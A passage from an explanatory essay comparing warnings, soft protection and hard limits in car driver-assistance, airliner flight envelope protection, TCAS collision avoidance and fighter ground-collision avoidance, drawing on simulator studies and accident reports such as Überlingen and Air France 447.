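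A driver who resists the car should be able to override it. The regulation's 2008 text (on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) already required that the driver be able to override any steering assistance by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. A car that meets this condition can offer only soft protection.

### Why a swerve is harder to automate than a stop

Braking keeps the car in its lane, where the main new danger is a rear-end collision. Swerving takes it into space that someone else may be using, so the system has to know what is beside and behind the car as well as in front. Suppose a car swerves at 80 km/h into a lane where another is approaching from behind at 130 km/h. If the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap has to be at least 33 metres to avoid a collision.

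Braking also helps when it is late or incomplete, because any loss of speed makes the impact milder. An incomplete swerve may only turn a frontal impact into an impact on one corner, or leave the car in front of oncoming traffic. The machine can also brake lightly while it gathers more evidence, but it cannot easily swerve tentatively.

Then there are the driver's hands. When a driver and a machine both brake, they are trying to do the same thing, but in steering they can pull in opposite directions. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give a common formula for mixing the two:

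steering applied = λ × driver's steering + (1 − λ) × machine's steering

λ is the driver's share of the steering, from 0 (the machine steers alone) to 1 (the driver steers alone). At 0.5 the two steering inputs are averaged, so if the driver steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the machine steers 10 degrees right, the car goes straight into it.

Mixing the driver's steering commands with the machine's requires steer-by-wire, in which electronics connect the steering wheel to the tyres and the car can steer differently from how the driver turns the wheel. Alternatively, the machine can apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver feels what it is doing and can push back.

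### Warning, stiffening or blocking

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba have used driving simulators to compare these ways of intervening. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compares a warning with automatic action. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Ten students drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway while answering a simple sum every three seconds, which partly distracted them from the traffic. Lane closures created two kinds of danger. In the first, the student had to change lanes while a faster car was in the blind spot, and the automatic action, called hard protection, was to cancel the student's steering. In the second, a car cut in ahead and braked, and the automatic action was to brake.

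Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai then tested soft protection, a slightly heavier steering wheel, in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008). Itoh gives the crash counts in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*. Muslim and Itoh later compared soft and hard protection in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, with 40 drivers, ten for each condition.

| Danger | No help | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection or automatic braking |
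|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes, car in blind spot (Inagaki and Itoh) | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Not tested | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes (Inagaki and Itoh) | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Not tested | 0 of 20 |
| Changing lanes, four situations (Itoh) | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | Not tested |
| Changing lanes, four situations (Muslim and Itoh) | 27 of 40 | Not tested | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

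The students accepted automatic braking as readily as the warning. For lane changes, they rated hard protection as no less effective than the warning but significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture from these ratings that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

The students who preferred the warning were not clearly giving up any safety. The 2006 lane-change counts do not show that automatic action prevented accidents better than warnings, as Inagaki and Sheridan write that it did in these experiments. One crash against three in 20 is too small a difference to favour either system. Every student also drove without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with both systems.

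Later results complicate the conjecture. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared all three designs when a vehicle was in the driver's blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and this time drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. Soft protection was hardly better than a warning. Itoh and Inagaki concluded that designers may sometimes depart from human-centred automation.

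Surprise may explain the difference. Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2007 that participants accepted a machine that acted on its own as long as its actions could not surprise them. Drivers have good reason to be surprised when they turn the wheel and the car doesn't follow because of a vehicle they cannot see. Inagaki and Itoh suggest using soft protection instead, or announcing the intervention as it happens (level 6.5).

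Soft protection can also confuse people. Itoh thinks one driver who crashed with it felt the wheel stiffen but assumed this was because of a car visible in the mirror rather than the hidden one alongside. In a related study, drivers became better at recognising the hidden vehicle when a side mirror swivelled to show it.

### When the machine has missed something

In all but one of these comparisons, the machine could apparently detect every danger. The exception was an experiment with 48 drivers by Alzamili, who also publishes as Husam Muslim. Half the drivers had soft protection, which raised the torque needed to turn the steering wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres. The other half had hard protection, which disconnected the steering wheel and kept the car in its lane, and tones told the driver when this started and ended. Drivers in both groups kept control of the pedals.

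Each driver met two dangers that the system could detect, both of them vehicles in the blind spot, and two that it could not. In one of the undetectable dangers, a car came up fast from behind. In the other, the system detected a motorcycle in the blind spot, but once the driver had returned to the lane, the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped. Braking alone was almost certain to fail, so the driver had to steer.

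| Crashes in 48 dangerous events | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable danger: with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Detectable danger: with the vehicle ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Undetectable danger: with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Undetectable danger: with the vehicle ahead | 9 | 20 |
| Total (96 events) | 39 | 43 |

Hard protection prevented four crashes when the machine could detect the danger and added eight when it could not. By these counts, it is the safer design only if the machine misses the danger in fewer than one in three dangerous lane changes. That may well be true in real traffic, but the experiment cannot show whether it is, because Alzamili chose the mix of detectable and undetectable dangers.

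Drivers with hard protection also braked later. Alzamili suggests that the car distracted them when it stopped following the steering wheel. Drivers accepted hard protection more than soft protection when the system could detect the danger, and less when it could not. This suggests that people's judgment of a machine that blocks them depends partly on whether it turns out to be right.

Muslim and Itoh's second experiment included a compromise between hard and soft protection. The car took over the steering if the other vehicle was in the driver's blind spot and otherwise only stiffened the wheel. Drivers crashed in 5 of 40 events with the compromise, compared with 0 with hard protection and 10 with soft protection. They trusted the compromise more than hard protection.

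In a third experiment, 42 drivers used this system over several weeks. They crashed in 77 of 168 events without it. With it, they crashed in 26 after reading its manual, then in 8 and later in none after practical training. Since they faced the same four kinds of danger each time, they may have learned both the dangers and the system.

Inagaki gives an example of why blocking the wheel can be dangerous. A petrol tanker brakes so suddenly that the driver behind it cannot stop in time and steers into the next lane without looking. If the car locks the steering because another car is approaching in that lane, the driver will probably push harder on the wheel and hit the tanker.

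Inagaki prefers soft protection for lane changes because, even without an emergency, the machine cannot determine whether the driver has failed to notice the other car or has judged it far enough away.

### What happens on real roads

Simulators probably exaggerate how much these systems help. In the 2006 simulator experiment, a warning cut lane-change crashes from 13 to 1. *Effects of blind spot monitoring systems on police-reported lane-change crashes* found that vehicles with blind-spot monitoring had 14% fewer police-reported lane-change crashes than vehicles without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 24%).

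The gap is unsurprising because the researchers staged dangers that their system was built to detect, for students who were expecting a test. On the road, a driver may have switched the system off or may ignore it. The simulator is more useful for ranking designs than for predicting how many crashes they will prevent.

Blind-spot monitoring only warns the driver, so the 14% does not show how much a stiffer steering wheel would add. Lane-keeping systems offer a hint, because in the PARTS data those that steered the car back prevented slightly more road-departure crashes than those that only warned. That gain was small compared with the gain from automatic braking.

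### The wrong pedal

Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. If a car parked 1.5 metres from a shop window accelerates towards it at 3 m/s², it reaches the window in one second, at 11 km/h. The driver has to realise within that second that their foot is on the wrong pedal, but is likely to press harder instead, thinking it is the brake.

Inagaki considers hard protection appropriate for a system that detects that the car is in a car park and treats a hard push on the accelerator as an error. The system holds the car back and brakes, however hard the driver presses. He distinguishes a mistake, in which the driver carries out a wrong intention, from a slip, in which the driver does something unintended. The machine cannot determine whether a lane change into another car's path is a mistake or a sound decision, but it can identify hard acceleration towards a wall as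 a slip because hardly anyone intends to do that.

Soft protection against pedal errors would also work badly because extra force on the wrong pedal only shows that the driver wants to stop. An accelerator that gave way to that force would speed up the car instead. Extra force on a stiff steering wheel is more useful evidence, because a driver who pushes through it is probably sure of the manoeuvre.

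Automatic emergency braking, however, often treats a hard press on the accelerator as a deliberate override. A car with both systems therefore has to determine from its speed and surroundings whether the press is an override or an error. It could get this wrong when, for instance, a driver trapped on a railway crossing behind a lowered barrier needs to accelerate towards the barrier from a standstill.

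UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that the UN's rule uses technology that detects objects in front of and behind the car to prevent sudden unwanted acceleration. It adds that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. The rule, Regulation No. 175, is dated 13 November 2024 (United Nations, 2024) and came into force on 23 June 2025. An amendment in force since 11 January 2026 covers light goods vehicles and adds more scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs, *Entry into force*, 2026).

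Crashes caused by pedal error are harder to count than rear-end crashes. Many happen at low speed in car parks, where the police may never record them, and the driver may sincerely insist on having braked. Regulators are still collecting evidence while they work on a global version of the rule. The papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* for March 2026 include an analysis of Korean cases, Canadian tests, a plan for a simulator experiment and a list of research questions.

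## How far should an aircraft limit what its pilots can do?

Airliner designers had to choose between hard and soft protection long before carmakers did. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has computers that stop its pilots from stalling it, rolling it too far or pulling up hard enough to break it. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners warn the pilot near similar limits and make the controls heavier, but a pilot who applies enough force can still exceed those limits.

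### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft stays controllable and intact. One boundary is the stall. A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) up to a critical angle, beyond which it falls. Another boundary is the maximum load factor, which is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g. A hard pull-up or flying too fast can overload the structure.

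In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. When an Airbus pilot pulls back on the sidestick, the stick does not set the position of the elevators on the tail. It asks for a certain load factor, and the computers work out how to produce it. Designers can then add a limit by programming the computers to ignore any part of the request that would take the aircraft outside the envelope. The A320's main limits are:

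| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Slightly below the stalling angle |
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g, or +2 g to 0 g with the flaps extended |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° at low speed), 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67°, returning to 33° if the pilot releases the stick |
| Speed | The nose rises automatically slightly above 350 knots or Mach 0.82 |

The bank and load limits match, because a level turn at 67° of bank takes about 2.5 g.

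Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stall protection makes the stick command the angle of attack instead of the load factor. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft returns to the threshold angle. If the pilot pulls it fully back, the angle rises to the maximum and stays there. The engines may also go to full thrust automatically.

The computers need reliable measurements to do this. According to Airbus (2023), the full set of protections survives any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove part or all of it. In what Airbus calls alternate law, the load limit remains, but a warning replaces the hard limit that prevents a stall. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly, with no limits. There is a good reason to drop the limits, because computers enforcing them on false data could push a healthy aircraft into a dive. But the pilots then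 lose protection just when something else has gone wrong. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the usual way to make automation safe, with a human expected to take over if the automation fails.

### The case for hard limits

Hard limits are most useful when the pilot has only seconds to avoid the ground. In a conventional airliner, the pilot sets full thrust and raises the nose at about 3° per second, because pulling faster risks a stall or structural damage. The pilot must then hold the nose at the angle where the stall warning starts, while the speed and the control forces keep changing. In an Airbus, the pilot selects full thrust and pulls the stick all the way back. The computers control how fast and how far the nose rises, and they also retract the speed brakes.

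At Cali, this might have saved the aircraft. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, cites the investigators' estimate that a 757 held exactly at the stall-warning angle could have been climbing 300 feet above where it struck the mountain. Rogers, an A320 captain and a critic of hard limits, wrote the paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, the American pilots' union.

John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, made the wider case for limits to Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*. He said that flying into terrain and losing control caused the most deaths, and that Airbus had asked how fly-by-wire could help prevent such accidents. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career, so Lauber saw little sense in letting pilots go above 2.5 g, which few had experienced.

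### The case for soft limits

The fly-by-wire Boeing 777 does not limit pilots to 2.5 g. As it nears a stall, the pilot gets warnings and the column becomes harder to pull. If the aircraft banks beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back. The pilot can overpower both forces. The magazine Airways sums up the approach as "command, don't constrain". Pilots can also turn off the main flight computers with a guarded switch that has no single equivalent on Airbus aircraft.

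Rogers argues that a hard limit replaces the pilot's possible error with the designer's, and he lists cases that designers had not foreseen:

- The F-16 fighter had hard limits, but its designers had not predicted a type of deep stall that pilots later met in flight. The limits left them too little control to recover, so they had to eject. The manufacturer later added an override.
- An A320 landing on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993 skimmed over the water, with too little weight on its wheels for the computers to register that it had landed. They locked out reverse thrust and the other braking devices, and the aircraft ran off the end. Airbus changed the logic, but without adding an override.

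Neither case involved a limit on an airliner's flight envelope, but both show that an interlock that is almost always right can be wrong in a critical situation.

Rogers also points out that American law makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. He thinks a pilot about to hit the ground should be able to bend the aircraft to avoid a crash. The structure allows for this because regulations require it to withstand 50% more than the 2.5 g limit, or about 3.8 g. A simple calculation that scales this strength to a lighter aircraft suggests that an A320 near the end of its flight might withstand 4.9 g, but Airbus's head of engineering told Rogers that no engineering analysis supported that figure.

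### What the extra g would buy

The value of the forbidden region depends on speed. The greatest load factor a wing can produce before it stalls is:

maximum load factor = (speed ÷ stalling speed)²

The 2.5 g limit matters only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, roughly the speed of a landing approach, the wing can produce only 1.7 g, and pulling past the critical angle of attack would reduce lift. The computers keep a small margin below the stall, so a perfect pilot could get slightly more lift than they allow, but an ordinary one would probably get less.

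In a fast dive it can matter a lot. If the pilot pulls out at a steady speed V and load factor n from a dive at angle θ, the height lost is:

(V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos θ) ÷ (n − 1)]

At 200 m/s (about 390 knots), with the load applied instantly, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost at 2.5 g | Height lost at 3.8 g |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 135 feet | 70 feet |
| 30° | 1,140 feet | 630 feet |
| 60° | 3,850 feet | 2,200 feet |

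So the override would help in a steep, fast dive close to the ground, which is rare for an airliner. Rogers describes such a dive in a simulator, in which a Boeing 727 recovered at 3.5 to 4 g, lost more than 5,000 feet and ended up less than 5,000 feet above the ground.

Supporters of hard limits reply that their aircraft should not get into such a dive. Rogers proposed a button on the stick that would add half a g with each press. Lauber objected that this could take a pilot straight into a stall, and that there were no data to base training on. Rogers also mentions unpublished research suggesting that heavier forces work badly as a warning on a small sidestick, so Airbus may have had little choice once it gave up the control column.

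### The 1985 China Airlines dive

Critics of hard limits usually cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g, tore off parts of the tail and landed safely in San Francisco. Rogers describes it as a case where a crew "needed or used" more than 2.5 g. The accident report supports the claim that the crew used that much but gives little reason to think they needed to.

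NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traces the dive to a loss of thrust in the outermost right engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the height while the speed fell, and used only the ailerons to counter the pull to the right. The captain watched the airspeed and did not apply rudder. About three and a half minutes after the trouble began, he disconnected the autopilot, when the aircraft was already banked 64°. (In Evans's retelling, the autopilot disconnected itself.) The 747 rolled over to the right, pitched 68° nose-down and entered cloud, where both pilots could no longer tell which way was up.

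The load peaked at 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and again at 5.1 g at about 19,000 feet. Both times the captain was still in cloud and disoriented. After the second peak, the recorded speed dropped to between 54 and 110 knots, well below the stalling speed of about 155 knots, so he had to lower the nose to pick up speed. He regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon.

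The pilot had enough height to recover without pulling 5.1 g. Even from a 60° dive at 250 m/s, a 2.5 g pull-out would have taken about 6,000 feet, and he had 19,000. He did not know the aircraft's attitude, and pulling harder could not fix that. The NTSB attributed all the damage to aerodynamic overload, so a load limit might have prevented it.

The dive is not clear evidence for hard limits either. Lauber told Evans that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, so the upset would never have developed. That is plausible, and a bank limit would also have resisted the roll, but nobody has tested how an Airbus would handle this failure. The 747SP had conventional controls, with none of the 777's warnings and resisting forces, so the accident is not a comparison of the two fly-by-wire designs. Inagaki argues that the crew did not realise the autopilot was about to reach the limit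 of its control because it gave no sign of how much control it was using to keep the wings level.

### The Hudson River landing

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 flew into a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. He had started the auxiliary generator almost at once, which kept the electrical power on and the full set of protections working.

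The protections limited how far the pilot could raise the nose to soften the landing. The aircraft was slow enough that the stall protection was active during the last 150 feet, and he held the stick fully back over the last 50 feet. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare", the pitch-up just before touchdown. NTSB (2010) says more cautiously that the protection may weaken the response to the stick, and that pilots should learn about this in training.

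The software that protects against a stall also damps slow oscillations in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. In *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017), a discussion on a pilots' forum, one contributor argues that Airbus should fade out this damping close to the ground. When the aircraft touched down on the Hudson, its nose was at 9.5°, compared with the 11° that Airbus recommended. It was descending at 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 assumed in the certification tests. The rear fuselage broke open and water came in.

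The main cause of the hard landing was low speed. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives the lowest normal approach speed with that flap setting as about 145 knots, and the aircraft touched down at about 125. Airbus sets that minimum at 1.23 times the stalling speed, which puts the stall at about 118 knots. At 125 knots, the wing could produce lift of at most about 1.12 times the aircraft's weight. Even if the pilot had used all of that lift, slowing the descent from 12.5 to 3.5 feet per second would have taken more than two seconds, and the aircraft was still losing speed.

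A system without hard limits might have allowed another degree or two of pitch and a somewhat softer landing. It would also have let the captain stall the aircraft 50 feet above the water, and he was not well placed to judge how close he was to a stall. He told investigators he thought he had kept the speed "safely above" the minimum, when it was 20 knots below. The NTSB noted that the protections allowed him to pull fully back without risking a stall. On the whole, the landing supports hard limits, but it also shows that the details of how they work can surprise a pilot even when they work as designed.

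### Air France 447

Less than five months later, on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft has three sets so that it can fly safely if one fails, but the ice affected them together. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law, a control mode without protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled back on the stick and climbed to almost 38,000 feet, losing speed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He kept pulling back for most of the descent, while the angle of attack rose above 40°. The aircraft hit the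 sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The hard limit that would have prevented this stall was no longer active, so the accident does not show that hard limits fail to prevent stalls. The crew had something close to what Rogers wanted for emergencies, the freedom to go past the limit with a warning, and they went past it without understanding that they had done so.

Losing protection in the hard cases is a real weakness in a design. Normally, an Airbus pilot can pull fully back without stalling, but the same movement can cause a fatal stall after a failure that the pilot may not have fully understood. Among the possible reasons why the crew of Air France 447 did not respond to the stall warning, the BEA listed the difficulty of recognising what a change to alternate law, in which stall protection is lost, implied. The warning was also misleading. It stopped when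 the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and it came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

A Boeing 777 would not necessarily have done better, because its protections also drop out when its computers lose reliable air data. Its control columns are linked, so each pilot can see and feel the other pulling, whereas the Airbus sidesticks move independently. But that difference affects how the pilots share control and is separate from how firmly the aircraft limits them.

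### Comparing the two designs

The closest thing to a direct test is in Rogers's paper. His committee flew simulated escapes from terrain in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when pilots made a fixed control input, but pilots reached and held a target faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more g, but did not necessarily lose less height. In the A330, pulling the stick fully back worked better than pitching up at a gentler 3° per second, yet none of the American airlines flying Airbus aircraft had adopted full back stick as their procedure, because they did not think it prudent. United Airlines changed its procedure as a result of the tests.

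The committee still preferred soft limits. It called this a subjective judgment, based on the possibility of situations that designers had not foreseen. Its ideal was hard limits that the pilot could switch off. The flight results deserve some trust because they went against the union's own position. However, the evaluation pilots knew what to expect and flew aircraft with working sensors, so the results cannot show how either design would perform with a surprised crew or a failed computer.

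Accident records are weaker evidence than they appear. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% less frequent in the latest generation of airliners with flight envelope protection. It does not explain how it calculated this, and newer aircraft also differ from older ones in their displays, warning systems and often operators. Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection. If the 89% includes them, it is evidence for envelope protection in general, whether hard or soft.

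Fatal accidents are now too rare to show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Suppose that aircraft with soft limits lost control once in 20 million flights and those with hard limits once in 40 million. After 100 million flights each, one would expect five accidents with soft limits and two or three with hard limits, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

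## Should collision avoidance advise the pilot or fly the aircraft?

Envelope protection limits what pilots can demand of an aircraft, but they still choose where it goes. Avoiding a collision requires choosing a manoeuvre and flying it, often within seconds. In most airliners, a computer chooses the manoeuvre and the pilots fly it, while in the F-16 fighter a computer does both.

### How two aircraft agree on a way out

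The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate when another aircraft will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew 48 seconds before that moment. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend", which normally calls for a rate of 1,500 feet per minute. These figures come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, on a collision near Überlingen.

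If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". According to the FAA, the system aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If either climbing or descending would achieve this gap, it picks the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. Recommending a single maneuver to the crew is level 4 on the scale of automation.

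Suppose two aircraft at the same height receive advisories 35 seconds before they would meet. The pilots respond after the five seconds they are allowed and change their vertical speed at a quarter of a g. Each aircraft then moves about 700 feet up or down. If the first crew descends as advised, the gap depends on the second:

| What the second crew does | Vertical gap when the aircraft meet |
|---|---|
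| Climbs as advised | About 1,400 feet |
| Stays level | About 700 feet |
| Descends against the advice | None |

TCAS can therefore cope with a pilot who does nothing, but not with one who does the opposite of what it advises. In the bottom row, the first crew's correct response takes them into the other aircraft.

### The collision near Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling them and an Airbus on another frequency while his colleague rested. Because of maintenance work, he had no visual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried eleven times to phone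 him.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. In the same second, TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain begins to descend as advised |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory, and the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down |
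| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster, and its crew does |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports the descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The investigators concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. An automated response in the Boeing would not have saved it, because its pilots were already doing what an autopilot would have done. If the Tupolev's autopilot had flown its advisory, the two aircraft would probably have passed well clear of each other.

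TCAS advised the Boeing to descend because it was lower than the Tupolev, by only about 50 feet. If the Tupolev had been the lower aircraft, TCAS would presumably have advised it to descend, which is what the controller had told its crew to do.

TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set these limits because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the system. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost together and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so neither crew received a reversal.

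MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) traces a change to this logic to a 2004 proposal, made after Europeans noticed weaknesses in it when one aircraft does not follow its advisory. According to the FAA, the next version of TCAS, 7.1, handles such vertical chases better. It also replaces the vague instruction "Adjust vertical speed" with "Level off".

### Who should the pilot obey?

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. Their flight manual described controllers' instructions, together with looking outside, as the most important means of avoiding a collision, although the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The crew had never practised with TCAS because their simulators didn't have it. The controller had also given his instruction before TCAS issued its advisory, and the investigators assumed that the crew would otherwise have followed TCAS.

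International rules were no clearer, leaving pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict, which is close to the principle of human-centred automation. The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but added that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". A pilot at night cannot judge the geometry of a fast encounter by eye, and does not see the advice the other crew receives.

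In October 2002, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow advisories even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO (the UN's aviation agency) and national authorities later gave advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to Airbus (2023). Inagaki notes that a pilot may still disregard an advisory that is certainly wrong, but that flying opposite to an advisory is especially risky because the advisories are coordinated.

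TCAS reverses the usual division of authority, because the system selects the manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out. The pilot may refuse, but this is hardly ever wise. Leaving the manoeuvre to pilots therefore makes sense only if they carry it out reliably.

### How well pilots follow the advice

Pilots often do not fly collision avoidance advisories correctly. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, reached this conclusion in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) after comparing advisories with radar recordings from the core of European airspace. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, cites twelve months of such data, in which crews followed 38% of advisories correctly and moved in the opposite direction in 34%.

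Simple "climb" and "descend" advisories did no better. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with them never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

EUROCONTROL says that its study is not well suited to determining whether this makes flying less safe. Many advisories occur when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and some crews could see the other aircraft. A wrong response in a harmless encounter does no damage, but the crew cannot know which encounters are harmless.

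In an experiment at Georgia Tech, Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied on average for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Compliance may have been higher than in the radar data because it was defined differently, or because pilots in an experiment expect something to happen.

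### Connecting TCAS to the autopilot

At the time of the Überlingen collision, Boeing instructed pilots in its training manual to disconnect the autopilot when an advisory required a manoeuvre, so they took over the flying when they had the least time to act. Airbus chose to let the autopilot fly the advisory because, it says, crews sometimes do not comply as expected, or manoeuvre too weakly or too hard.

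European regulators first approved the function for the A380. If the autopilot is on, it flies the avoidance manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it, according to Flight International. A pilot flying by hand follows guidance on the main display instead. The automatic response is soft protection, close to level 6.5, since the crew hears the advisory as the aircraft begins the manoeuvre.

The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, asked that collision avoidance systems work both with the autopilot flying and with the pilot following the guidance by hand. It accepted that automatic responses could prevent pilots from overreacting or steering the aircraft in the wrong direction.

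The main case for automating the response is that the autopilot flies in the right direction at the right rate. Reacting faster is only a small part of the benefit. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, describes a trial in Toulouse in which the automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds, but pilots should already respond within five. At 1,500 feet per minute, each second saved adds 25 feet to the gap, whereas a crew that flies the wrong way can remove all 1,400 feet of it.

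The value of automatic response also depends on how many aircraft have the function. If 22% of crews respond in the wrong direction, and the two crews in an encounter err independently, exactly one crew goes the wrong way in 34% of encounters. The figure falls to 22% if one aircraft responds automatically, and approaches zero only if both do. In September 2021, only 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft had the function, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. All A350s and A380s have it, as do new A330s since 2012 and new A320s since 2017.

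Automation does not remove the pilot's doubts. In the Georgia Tech experiment, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have taken over when they saw their aircraft heading for the altitude of the traffic it was supposed to avoid, because that is when the automation's plan looks most wrong from the cockpit.

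ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, chooses its advice differently. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a long set of rules. For ACAS X, they built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move and assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and reversals. A computer then applied the expected-value rule described earlier to millions of possible encounters, finding the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each. The aircraft carries the results as a table. The model allows for pilots who respond late or not at all, instead of assuming a standard response.

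The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, still issues advisories, which an autopilot may or may not fly. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can respond automatically. A remote pilot may have a delayed link or none, and cannot look out of the window to judge whether to overrule the advice.

### Auto GCAS: a fighter that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots dive and turn hard close to the ground on purpose, which puts them at a risk of crashing into it that airline crews rarely face. According to Air Force Magazine, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Often the pilot is disoriented, or has fainted because a hard turn drained blood from the brain.

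The US Air Force first tried warnings, putting six different systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond, and the warnings often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off. In the earlier model of warnings and actions, the chance that the operator responds properly (R) was close to zero when a response was most needed.

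The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself, in these steps:

1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
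4. As that path comes close to the profile, arrowheads converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds.
5. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

Predicting the escape path works much better than setting a minimum height. The formula used earlier for airliners gives the height a fighter loses in a 5 g pull-out at 250 m/s (about 490 knots), once its wings are level:

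| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-out |
|---|---|
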